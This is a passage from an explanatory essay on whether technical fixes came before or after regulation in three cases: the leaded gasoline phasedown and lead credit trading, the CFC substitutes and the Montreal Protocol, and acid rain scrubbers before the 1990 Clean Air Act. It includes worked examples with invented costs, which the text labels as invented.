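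This sequence is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation follows technology. The first limits led companies to buy equipment, which then gave them a reason to support stricter limits. The weak claim fits better, since EPA analysts considering a much tighter limit in the mid-1980s thought it feasible partly because large refiners already had the technology.

### How the phasedown and lead trading worked

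The 1982 rules counted only leaded gasoline, so a refinery could no longer meet its limit by selling more unleaded fuel. The dates below come from Newell and Rogers.

| From | Limit (grams per leaded gallon) | Trading and saving |
|---|---|---|
| November 1982 | 1.1 | Refineries can trade with others in the same size class, and with all refineries from July 1983 |
| January 1985 | 1.1 | Refineries can also save unused credits ("banking") |
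| July 1985 | 0.5 | Trading and banking continue |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | No new credits, but refineries can use or buy saved ones |
| January 1988 | 0.1 | Every refinery must meet the limit itself |
| January 1996 | Ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles | None |

A refinery earned credits, measured in grams of lead, by staying below the limit:

credits = (limit − actual lead per gallon) × gallons of leaded gasoline

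Suppose a large refinery and a small one each made 10 million gallons of leaded gasoline in the third quarter of 1985, when the limit fell from 1.1 to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon. Each had to remove 0.6 grams per gallon, or 6 million grams. Suppose also that removing a gram cost the large refinery 1 cent and the small one, with its older equipment, 6 cents. These costs are invented, but a credit price of 3 cents a gram is realistic, since credits sold for about 2 to 5 cents once banking began.

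| | Large refinery | Small refinery | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without trading | $60,000 | $360,000 | $420,000 |
| Lead per gallon with trading | 0.2 grams | 0.8 grams | 0.5 grams on average |
| Cost of removing lead | $90,000 | $180,000 | $270,000 |
| Payment for 3 million credits | Receives $90,000 | Pays $90,000 | None |
| Final cost | $0 | $270,000 | $270,000 |

Together, the two refineries use as much lead as they would have without the trade, but they spend $150,000 less. The large one gains $60,000 and the small one $90,000. In practice, each extra gram costs more to remove than the last, so refineries would stop trading once removing another gram cost both of them about the same.

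Banking similarly let refineries save credits for later use. If the large refinery had saved its 3 million credits until early 1986, when the limit allowed it only 1 million grams of lead a quarter, it could have used 4 million grams in one quarter, or 0.4 grams per gallon. That would have given it a few more months to install equipment.

Refineries traded and banked lead credits heavily. Traded credits rose from about 7 percent of the lead in use in 1983 to more than half in 1987. The EPA had expected refineries to bank up to 9.1 billion grams, saving up to $226 million, and they banked 10.6 billion. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but the figure is rough because the EPA never collected full data on credit prices.

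Trading also made cheating easier. By 1986 some 600 businesses, mostly large service stations, were earning credits by diluting leaded gasoline with alcohol. The industry had dismissed alcohol sixty years earlier, but it worked well enough. The businesses' reports were full of errors, and some companies sold credits for gasoline they had never made. The EPA began auditing in 1985, and in 1987 it proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

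### What the EPA thought the final cut was worth

Before lowering the limit to 0.1 grams, the EPA compared the costs and benefits. In its 1985 estimates, which Newell and Rogers give in 1983 dollars, the agency expected refining costs to rise by $608 million in 1986 and the benefits to reach $7.8 billion. Lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, which prevents heart attacks and strokes, accounted for $5.9 billion of the benefits. The evidence linking lead to blood pressure was new, so the agency also gave a total without those benefits. It came to $1.9 billion, about three times the cost.

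The estimate for children was only $600 million because it covered medical treatment and remedial teaching but not lost intelligence or future earnings. The EPA expected drivers to save more, $1.1 billion on maintenance and fuel, partly because lead corrodes engines and exhaust systems. If that estimate was right, removing lead would have paid for itself even without health benefits, yet the market had not removed it.

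Newell and Rogers attribute only about 36 percent of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988 to the health rule's limits on refineries, which kept more than half a million tons of lead out of the air. The rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel. The rule that the EPA had written to protect catalytic converters therefore did more to reduce lead during that decade than the health rule did.

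### Europe and the rest of the world

Europe moved later, although American refiners had by then shown that unleaded gasoline was practical. A 1978 European directive capped lead at 0.40 grams per litre from 1981, or about 1.5 grams per US gallon. It also barred member countries from setting a limit below 0.15 grams, so none could ban leaded gasoline. A 1985 directive required countries to make unleaded fuel available. Löfgren and Hammar (1999), in *The Phase-Out of Leaded Gasoline in the EU*, consider the introduction of catalytic converters the turning point, as it was in the United States. Most European countries required converters from the mid or late 1980s, again to control pollutants other than lead.

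Governments also taxed leaded gasoline more heavily, so unleaded was cheaper at the pump in all nine countries that Löfgren and Hammar studied. Many people kept buying leaded fuel anyway. Drivers of older cars had heard that unleaded would wear out their engine valves, though several studies had found almost no difference in maintenance costs. In the countries that had finished the switch by 1996, only 30 to 60 percent of cars had converters, so many owners of older cars must have changed fuel without trouble. France, Greece, Portugal and the United Kingdom still sold leaded gasoline in 1997. This is evidence against the idea that a cheap remedy makes regulation unnecessary, since not everyone switched even though unleaded cost less. The European Union banned most leaded gasoline in 2000.

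Poorer countries took longer still. In 1996 the World Bank called for a worldwide phase-out, estimating that the health savings were worth more than ten times the cost. It described the alternatives as "commercially available and technically well understood". Twenty-five African countries agreed to a phase-out plan in 2001. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. Unleaded fuel had been generally available in the United States for almost 50 years by then.

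### Aviation fuel, where limits have waited for a replacement

The 1996 American ban did not cover aircraft. About 175,000 small piston-engine planes and helicopters still fly in the United States, and they burned about 180 million gallons of leaded fuel in 2023, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). Many of the less powerful engines can run on unleaded fuels already on sale, but those fuels do not have enough octane for high-performance engines. Engine failure is also more dangerous in an aircraft than in a car.

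For aviation fuel, the government has largely waited for a fix before limiting lead. In 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from aircraft endangers public health, which obliges the FAA to write a rule limiting lead in the fuel, but the FAA plans to start on the rule only when it has more data on the replacements. A 2024 law sets a goal of ending leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. It also directs the FAA to stop airports from restricting the main leaded fuel until a suitable replacement exists or those dates arrive.

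Three companies or partnerships have developed high-octane unleaded fuels. AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes where each stood in the summer of 2026:

| Fuel | Developer | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| G100UL | General Aviation Modifications, Inc. | Approved in 2022 for all spark-ignition airplane engines |
| 100R | Swift Fuels | Approved for more than 1,200 engine models; wider approval expected in 2027 |
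| UL100E | LyondellBasell and VP Racing | Still in testing; approval expected in 2027 |

Whether this amounts to a ready fix is disputed. Earthjustice's *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), from an environmental law group, argue that approved unleaded fuels already exist for nearly all of these aircraft. The FAA replies in effect that approval is not enough, because it doesn't yet know what modifications each aircraft will need or what they will cost. None of the developers supports mixing its fuel with a competitor's, which matters to a pilot refuelling away from home. Only 212 airports sell any unleaded aviation fuel. The replacements are past the prototype stage, but they are not yet widely sold and their total cost is not known.

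California adopted a binding ban on the sale of leaded aviation fuel before a replacement was widely available. The ban takes effect on January 1, 2031. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA expects to finish comparing the three fuels in spring 2027 and to gather experience with them in the market until mid-to-late 2028, but has set no firm schedule for the national switch. In November 2026, federal auditors were still asking Alaska's pilots about fuel supply and operating costs, according to *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas* (Ryan, 2026).

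## CFCs and the ozone layer: which came first, the substitutes or the treaty

In 1928 Thomas Midgley and two colleagues at General Motors identified CFCs, which contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, as refrigerants. Unlike the refrigerants then in use, CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, and they cost little to make. By the 1970s manufacturers also used them to propel hairspray, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. The Montreal Protocol and its later amendments have since ended almost all CFC production. People who believe that technology leads regulation and people who believe that regulation leads technology both cite the treaty as their best example.

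### Spray cans, the easy part

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were stable enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. A chlorine atom can break up an ozone molecule and then break up another. According to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013), Molina and Rowland thought one chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules. They estimated that releasing a million tons of CFCs a year would eventually thin the ozone layer by 7 to 13 percent. A thinner layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

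Spray cans accounted for more than half of CFC sales and were the easiest use to replace. Their substitutes clearly came before regulation. Hydrocarbon gases could propel hairspray just as well, and a pump or a roll-on stick needed no propellant. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that the alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch. In the United States, Johnson Wax dropped CFCs in 1975 and advertised the fact. Consumers boycotted its competitors, and almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978.

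Most European governments had access to the same science and products, but they did not follow. European companies sold CFC-free sprays in the United States while telling their own governments that no alternatives existed. As late as 1987, cosmetic and household sprays made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does. A cheap substitute was therefore not enough to lead to regulation in Europe.

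### From stalled controls to a treaty

In 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze the other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise a lobby group of producers and users, and the EPA did not adopt the proposal. The science also seemed to be moving in the industry's favour. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, reports that the National Academy of Sciences had predicted a 16 percent loss of ozone but lowered its forecast to 2 to 4 percent in the early 1980s.

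By then DuPont had spent about $70 million looking for substitutes, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Chemists had known many of the candidates, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), for decades. For example, replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, a common refrigerant, with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which breaks down sooner, so less of its chlorine reaches the stratosphere. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. But chemists did not yet know how toxic each candidate was, how to make most of them cheaply in quantity, or whether they would work in existing equipment.

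The producers stopped this research around 1980. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate and do research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica had been disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and its cause was still in dispute when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998. It also covered three halons, chemicals used to fight fires.

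The outcome of the treaty talks was uncertain until the end, according to Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator. President Reagan unexpectedly overruled the treaty's opponents in his administration. Britain, the main European opponent, handed over the presidency of the European Community, which left Belgium, Denmark and Germany leading the Community's side of the talks. Neither change depended on progress with substitutes.

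In March 1988 a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6 percent in winter. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in London in 1990 and brought the date forward in Copenhagen in 1992.

| Date | Rule or commitment | State of the substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | US ban on nonessential CFC sprays | Cheap and already on sale |
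| 1980–81 | Industry blocks wider US limits | Producers stop research for other uses |
| 1986 | DuPont supports international limits | DuPont restarts research |
| September 1987 | Montreal: CFCs cut by half by 1998 | HFC-134a, the leading refrigerant candidate, not in commercial production |
| March 1988 | DuPont promises to leave the CFC business | Producers have begun joint toxicity tests |
| June 1990 | London: CFCs phased out by 2000 | First HFC-134a plants due within months |
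| November 1992 | Copenhagen: most CFCs phased out by 1996 | Electronics makers well on the way to replacing CFCs |

### What DuPont stood to gain

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its support for international limits in September 1986 split the industry. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute this change mainly to the company's commercial interests. The 1978 ban had left American producers with too many factories. Prices hardly rose in real terms for more than a decade, and US companies lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, while European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. By 1987 CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue.

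The substitutes were a better business for DuPont than CFCs. They were harder to make, which would keep out small competitors, and DuPont expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Most customers could afford this because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator or air conditioner. But nobody would buy the substitutes unless governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. An international treaty suited DuPont better than a strict American law because it would also bind the company's European rivals.

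DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. Two of the company's scientists did conclude in 1986 that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, but the evidence does not show which consideration mattered more. DuPont did not get the transition of 20 to 30 years that it preferred. As the treaty was signed, it still argued publicly that the science justified a cap on production but no immediate cut. Congress later taxed DuPont's windfall profits on CFCs and restricted HCFCs, which the company had planned to rely on.

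### Pielke against Parson

Political scientist Roger Pielke uses this case to argue that substitutes came before regulation. In *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken*, he points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives just before and after the treaty, and in 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". Pielke concludes that DuPont backed regulation largely because it had alternatives to sell.

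Edward Parson, the historian of the ozone treaties, replies that DuPont had nothing ready to sell. In his letter to Grist, he says the threat of regulation returned in 1986, and that DuPont then told an EPA workshop exactly what it had said in 1979, because it had done no more research in between. All through the negotiations, US producers protested that nobody had proved the alternatives. The breakthroughs came from early 1988 onward. There were many of them, each for a particular chemical in a particular use. (Grist's own introduction to the letter wrongly dates the signing to 1988. The error matters because it hides the fact that DuPont's decision to leave the business came six months after the treaty.)

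Pielke's best reply is that if Parson is right that companies started in 1986 and had workable products within three years, the problem was "in effect technologically trivial", and we can learn little from its history about harder problems such as climate change. This is a fair warning about how far the lesson extends, but it does not show that the substitutes came first, because even an easy problem can go unsolved until somebody has a reason to work on it.

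Parson has the stronger argument about dates. A 1980 patent on a manufacturing process did not mean that a product was available, and in 1988 the trade press did not expect HFC-134a in commercial quantities before 1993. The patents from around 1987 and the remark about a billion-pound market are what one would expect from a company responding to a rule. Pielke also misreads Parson's statement that the industry's cautious endorsement of a freeze in August 1986 was entirely a response to science and "not a bit about availability of alternatives". Pielke takes this as an explanation of the regulation as a whole.

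Parson also says the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough came from a 1993 article in *International Environmental Affairs* based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. He probably means an article that Maxwell co-wrote that year on Britain's response to the ozone problem. By 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe were crediting DuPont with only "limited" progress on substitutes before the treaty, and described the breakthrough as something European producers had feared.

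Karen Litfin's chicken-and-egg view, that regulation needed only the promise of substitutes, falls between the two. The events of 1986 partly support her. According to Parson, environmental advocates and EPA officials persuaded people to reinterpret DuPont's old message as meaning that several years of work and a higher price would produce usable substitutes. He thinks this helped the negotiations "a little". But the promise of substitutes was about the same in 1986 as in 1979, so it can't explain why governments acted in the later period and not the earlier one. The ozone hole is a more plausible explanation.

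The treaty is still a weaker counterexample to the strong claim than the 1970 limits on car exhaust, because much of the first 50 percent cut was easy. European countries could make large cuts by copying the American ban on sprays. Users everywhere could repair leaks and recycle old refrigerant, which a team of experts assembled by the EPA concluded in 1987 would cost less than the new chemicals. Companies already produced HCFC-22 on a large scale, although its toxicity limited where they could use it. The United States, however, had already banned sprays in 1978. It agreed to halve its remaining CFC use, mostly in refrigeration, foam and solvents, when the same team expected the new chemicals to cost three to five times as much as CFCs and nobody had finished testing them.

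### Did the treaty cause the research?

In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), the economist Eugenie Dugoua used data to test whether the substitutes or the treaty came first. She listed 14 molecules, all HCFCs or HFCs, that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She then searched US patents and scientific articles for every known name of each molecule, including 39 other names for HCFC-22 alone. The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Few dated from before 1987, and the numbers rose steeply afterwards.

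A rise after 1987 could have other causes, such as a general boom in chemical research. Dugoua therefore needed chemicals with similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone, and chose from a group that US law lists as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. She kept the 28 whose numbers had followed the most similar trend before 1987 and calculated:

effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison chemicals after − comparison chemicals before)

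The result was about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. The number of articles rose by more than 500 percent.

These figures are probably too high, because 40 percent of the patents mention more than one molecule and the method counts those patents more than once. Dugoua's alternative method treats the 14 substitutes as one and counts each document once. It compares them with a "synthetic control", an average of other chemicals weighted to match the substitutes' record before the treaty. This gives much smaller increases, about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles, but they are still large enough to show that most of the patented work came after the treaty.

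Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had kept inventions secret until they were sure of a market. If they had, they would have rushed to patent them before competitors did once governments signed the treaty, and monthly patent filings would have jumped in late 1987. Filings rose gradually instead. Companies that had never patented anything on these molecules filed 43 percent of the later patents, and their filings followed much the same trend as those of established companies. DuPont and Allied, another large producer, did apply within weeks of the signing for some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start but not a finished solution.

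Public alarm about the ozone hole does not seem to explain the rise in patents either. Patents increased just as sharply for six substitutes with purely industrial uses, where consumer pressure could not have played a part.

The study is less able to separate the effect of the treaty from that of the science. The panel's report of March 1988 would have led companies to expect stricter limits even without the treaty, and the estimates also include any effect of the 1990 and 1992 amendments. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of knowledge, and they hardly reflect DuPont's $70 million of research in the 1970s. The evidence is strong that companies did most of this work because they expected regulation, and somewhat weaker that the signing in Montreal created that expectation.

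By contrast, Dugoua found no sign that the 1978 ban on sprays increased research on the 14 molecules. Companies could comply with products they already had, so they had no reason to invent anything.

### Why countries sign cheap treaties, and how that can change

Induced innovation alters a pessimistic theory of why treaties succeed. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett published a model in which each country pays for its own pollution cuts but all countries share the benefit, so each would like the others to cut while it does little. No world government can force a country to join or stay, so a treaty has to be in each member's own interest. Barrett found that many countries will join only when cuts are cheap, in which case they would have made most of the cuts without a treaty. Economists have often used the Montreal Protocol as an example of this. In 1987 the EPA estimated that the benefits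 of controlling CFCs, mostly from avoided cancers, were far greater than the costs.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that ten countries each emit 100 tonnes of a gas, and that every tonne avoided is worth $1 to each of them, or $10 to all ten together. A country acting alone will pay up to $1 a tonne. Now suppose they sign a treaty that punishes violations with trade restrictions, which cost an offender $1 for every tonne it should have cut. A country will keep to the treaty only if

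cost of cutting a tonne ≤ its own benefit + the penalty it avoids

Here it will pay at most $2 a tonne. Suppose the first 50 tonnes cost $1.50 each to cut, and the other 50 cost $6 each because they require new chemicals.

| Cut | Cost per tonne | Gain from cheating, per tonne | Does the treaty hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, 1987 | $1.50 | −$0.50 | Yes |
| Second half, 1987 | $6.00 | $4.00 | No |
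| Second half, 1990, after research | $1.80 | −$0.20 | Yes |

A complete ban in 1987 would cost each country $375 and bring it $1,000 in benefits. The countries can't agree on one because each could save $4 a tonne by skipping the second half of the cuts, so they agree to only the first half. Making those cuts teaches companies how to make the next ones for $1.80 a tonne. Three years later, the same governments, with the same interests, can agree to a complete ban.

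Dugoua argues more generally that a modest but binding treaty lowers the cost of a stricter one. The stricter treaty works only if the cost falls far enough. If research had brought it down only to $3, cheating would still have paid $1 a tonne and the second agreement would have failed. Her data show that research increased but do not measure how much cheaper the cuts became.

The penalty matters as much as the research. Without it, cheating on the first half would have paid 50 cents a tonne and the process would never have begun. The Montreal Protocol's penalties are in its trade rules. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty within a year of the treaty taking effect. It also provided for later bans on importing products that contained CFCs, and required members to consider banning products made with them. From 1993, developing countries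 that had joined the treaty could no longer export CFCs to countries that had not.

These rules made it costly to stay outside the treaty. A country that refused to sign would lose its customers for CFCs and perhaps for refrigerators too, and a company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to such a country. The threat was credible because almost all the large producers had signed. Developing countries also had a ten-year grace period, and from 1990 a fund paid the extra costs of their transition. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

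### From half to nothing

The later agreements followed the technology much more closely than the original treaty had. DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. That year it also announced that it would start commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, years earlier than expected. Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, promised in April 1989 to stop making CFCs by 1995. Falkner argues that such decisions did more than any political or scientific development to make a full phase-out seem possible.

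Some of the most important fixes came from the industries that used CFCs. Chemical companies had expected CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, to be the hardest to replace. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based cleaner made with compounds from plants, and other manufacturers changed their processes so the boards no longer needed cleaning. Worldwide use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont had been looking for a chemical similar to CFC-113 to sell to these customers and lost most of them.

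Governments tied their promises to this progress. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would phase out CFCs by 2000 "provided that safe substitutes are available". The same year, a panel of technical experts advising the treaty's members reported that a cut of more than 95 percent was feasible by 2000, and the London meeting later made 2000 the deadline for a complete phase-out. In 1991 the panel thought that almost all use could end between 1995 and 1997, and the Copenhagen meeting moved the deadline to 1996. Litfin, whom Falkner quotes, attributes these revisions mainly to new measurements of ozone loss and rapid progress with alternatives.

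The amendments therefore support the weak claim that better technology brings stricter rules, but they came before every user was ready. Use of ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigeration and air conditioning was still rising in 1990. As the deadline approached, about 140 million American cars had air conditioners that relied on CFCs, and the US government had to ask DuPont to keep producing the chemicals for an extra year.

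The rules still worked. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade of the treaty. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, countries had phased out 99 percent of the chemicals it controlled. Only about 15 percent of the former uses had switched to HFCs or other fluorine-based chemicals. The rest used different technology, leaked less or disappeared. The argument over when DuPont could make HFC-134a therefore concerns a fairly small part of the eventual solution.

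### Could the cuts have started in 1975?

If so many of the fixes were simple, governments might have acted much earlier. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) estimated what would have happened if governments had responded to the 1974 warning immediately with already feasible technology. Co-author Mack McFarland was DuPont's atmospheric scientist during the treaty negotiations.

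Under the model's assumptions, spray cans worldwide used 97 percent less of the two main CFCs from 1975, and better servicing cut the remaining production by a quarter. The model also assumed that makers of rigid insulating foam used half as much CFC, and that HCFC-22 replaced a fifth of the CFC-12 in refrigeration from 1980. It then accounted for how slowly the gases leaked out of old equipment and how long they lasted in the air.

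In this scenario, the peak level of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine is about 20 percent lower over the middle latitudes and 30 percent lower over the poles. The ozone layer recovers about 20 years sooner, and the ozone hole closes about 25 years sooner. The hole still forms because too much CFC was already in the air or in equipment. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the early cuts would have prevented emissions equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, or about 16 percent of human carbon dioxide emissions in those years.

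The part about spray cans is convincing, since American companies made that change by 1978. Other parts use a loose definition of available technology. The scenario ends all use of CFC-113 in 1975, but AT&T did not announce its cleaner until 1988. The equipment for recycling refrigerant from cars and the method for halving CFCs in foam both date from 1989. Companies took these steps quickly once the treaty gave them a reason, and Willi and colleagues infer from this that the steps were possible earlier. That may be right, but someone would have had to do the research first. They also acknowledge that nobody in the 1970s had a credible estimate of the costs, and that scientists had not yet accepted the theory.

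The study is therefore better evidence about sprays than about refrigerators or electronics. For sprays, a fix was ready, but most of the world did not make its use mandatory for at least a decade. For many other uses, companies could have developed a fix but did not do so without the threat of a rule.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The substitutes later had to be replaced too. HCFCs still destroy some ozone, and the Copenhagen meeting added them to the list of controlled chemicals in 1992. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Environmental groups were already objecting to this when DuPont and ICI were racing to build their first HFC-134a plants.

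Hydrocarbons were an alternative to HFC-134a as a refrigerant, but the large manufacturers had rejected them. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used them. Germany's other manufacturers campaigned against the technology and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 percent of the country's household market. In the United States, safety rules about flammable gases kept hydrocarbon models off the market, and manufacturers stayed with HFC-134a.

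In 2007 the treaty's members moved up the phase-out of HCFCs, partly because new research had shown how much the treaty was slowing global warming. Governments had found no comparable way to phase out carbon dioxide, which comes from far more of the economy, but HFCs were made by the same industry as CFCs and for the same uses. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the treaty's members agreed to phase down HFCs as well, solely to protect the climate. Substitutes were again ready for some uses and not for others. Household refrigerators in Germany had used hydrocarbons for more than twenty years, and chemical companies had begun to sell hydrofluoroolefins, a new family of refrigerants that warm the climate much less, to replace some of the most harmful HFCs.

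## Acid rain: available controls and a decade of delay

Power companies could buy equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke almost twenty years before Congress passed a law against acid rain in 1990. European governments had access to the same equipment, and some required it years before others. Acid rain is therefore a test of whether an available technical fix is enough to produce regulation.

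### From coal smoke to acid

Coal contains sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide gas when the coal burns. Over the following hours or days the gas combines with oxygen and water in the air, often inside cloud droplets, to form sulphuric acid. The overall reaction is:

2 SO₂ + O₂ + 2 H₂O → 2 H₂SO₄

Nitrogen oxides form nitric acid in a similar way. The acids reach the ground in rain, snow or dry particles. Where soil and rock contain little limestone to neutralise them, the acids build up in lakes and dissolve aluminium out of the soil, which poisons fish. Clean rain has a pH of about 5.6. In the 1970s, rain in parts of the northeastern United States had a pH close to 4.1, so it contained about 30 times as much acid.

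The chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852, but for a century people thought of it as a problem of industrial towns. In 1967 and 1968 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from Britain and central Europe was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. Sweden presented evidence of this to a United Nations conference in Stockholm in 1972. That year the American ecologist Gene Likens and his colleagues reported acid rain in New Hampshire, and by 1974 they were warning that it affected much of the Northeast.

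An earlier remedy for local air pollution had made acid rain worse. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that American utilities built more than 400 tall smokestacks to meet the local air quality standards of the 1970s. The stacks, many over 500 feet high, kept the air near power stations clean by releasing sulfur dioxide so high that it came down as acid tens or hundreds of miles away.

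### Scrubbers and low-sulphur coal in the 1970s

A scrubber sprays the exhaust gas with a mixture of water and crushed limestone. The limestone reacts with the sulphur dioxide and holds the sulphur in a sludge, which many modern plants turn into gypsum. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, trace the method to London power stations in 1926. American utilities ignored it for about forty years because nothing required them to use it. In 1971, only three commercial scrubbers were running at American power plants.

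That December the EPA limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel they burned. The law required it to base the limit on technology that had been "adequately demonstrated". Utilities sued, arguing that scrubbers did not qualify.

They had a point. Early scrubbers corroded badly and clogged with solids. Operators sometimes had to shut a unit down after a few days and clear it with jackhammers or dynamite. One utility needed about forty people per shift to service a single section of its system. The EPA responded by paying for test scrubbers at a Kentucky power station and sharply increasing its research budget, partly to show the courts that the technology worked. For plants burning high-sulphur coal, the 1971 limit was thus a mild case of technology forcing.

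By the end of the 1970s, scrubbers were an ordinary commercial product, though a troublesome one. The number of American suppliers had grown from one to sixteen over the decade. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to require a percentage cut in emissions at new plants, and the resulting 1979 standard made scrubbers nearly compulsory at those plants. Utilities that had to buy scrubbers anyway had less reason to buy low-sulphur coal. Popp (2001) notes in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that the requirement was meant to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal.

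Scrubbers were still expensive. Taylor and colleagues compared the capital cost of removing 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide at a standard 500-megawatt plant and found that it halved over about twenty years, so the first buyers paid roughly double. Running costs fell with experience. Each time the total amount of electricity from scrubbed plants doubled, the cost of operation and maintenance fell to 83 percent of its previous level:

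cost after n doublings = original cost × 0.83ⁿ

Three doublings cut the cost to 57 percent of the original. Adding a scrubber to an old plant also costs more than building one into a new plant, and acid rain came mainly from old plants.

The alternative was to burn coal with less sulphur. Coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana is the cheapest in the country to mine and the lowest in sulphur, but most coal plants are along or east of the Mississippi. Until the late 1970s a federal commission set rail rates for coal, which kept western coal expensive in the East. Many eastern boilers also needed modifications to burn it. Washing coal before burning it was simpler but removed less than 30 percent of the sulphur.

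In 1980, acid rain had a ready fix in most respects. Utilities were already paying for scrubbers on new plants, which suggests that the price was tolerable there, though this was less clear for old plants.

### Why Congress waited until 1990

The rules of the 1970s applied mainly to new plants, so a utility could avoid them by keeping an old plant running. An acid rain law would have to cover those old plants, many of them in the Midwest. The lakes that worried people most were in the Northeast and Canada, so Midwestern customers would pay higher electricity bills largely for other people's benefit.

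The choice of remedy divided the coal states too. Letting utilities switch fuels would have cost miners in the Illinois Basin and parts of Appalachia work that would have gone to Wyoming, while requiring scrubbers would have made utilities pay more than they needed to. The most serious of the decade's several failed bills came in 1987. In one version, the federal government would have subsidised scrubbers, but that would have made taxpayers in cleaner states pay for the dirtier ones.

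Opponents also held strong positions in Washington. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, led the Senate's Democrats in the 1980s and decided what reached the floor when they held the majority. The Reagan administration argued that the science was too uncertain to justify the expense. It could point to the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, a ten-year research effort that Congress created in 1980 and that eventually cost about half a billion dollars. While the research continued, waiting for its results looked responsible.

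Then both obstacles disappeared within weeks. George H. W. Bush, who had promised during his campaign to act on acid rain, became president in January 1989. The same month, George Mitchell succeeded Byrd as majority leader. Mitchell had long sponsored acid rain bills, and his state, Maine, was downwind of the Midwest. Bush proposed a law in June. Byrd's amendment to compensate coal miners who lost their jobs failed in the Senate by one vote, and the bill then passed by 89 to 11 in the Senate and 401 to 21 in the House. The research programme's final assessment came out in 1991, too late to affect the vote.

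No technical change explains this date nearly as well. Scrubbers had improved a great deal, but gradually, and by 1989 the best could remove 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide. Rail freight had also been getting cheaper for a decade. These trends probably weakened the opposition and may have helped the 1990 bill win such large majorities, but they can't explain why a bill failed in 1987 and another passed three years later.

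The main new element in 1990 was permit trading, which the EPA had already tried with lead in gasoline. Trading eased the dispute over remedies because each utility could choose its own and Congress could give out permits to win over particular states.

Cost did influence how strict the law was. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, the government chose its target largely by finding the "elbow" of the cost curve, the point beyond which removing each further ton costs much more. This is consistent with what the weak claim about ready fixes would predict. The target also had to be large enough to satisfy environmental groups and honour Bush's promise.

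### The 1990 programme and its prices

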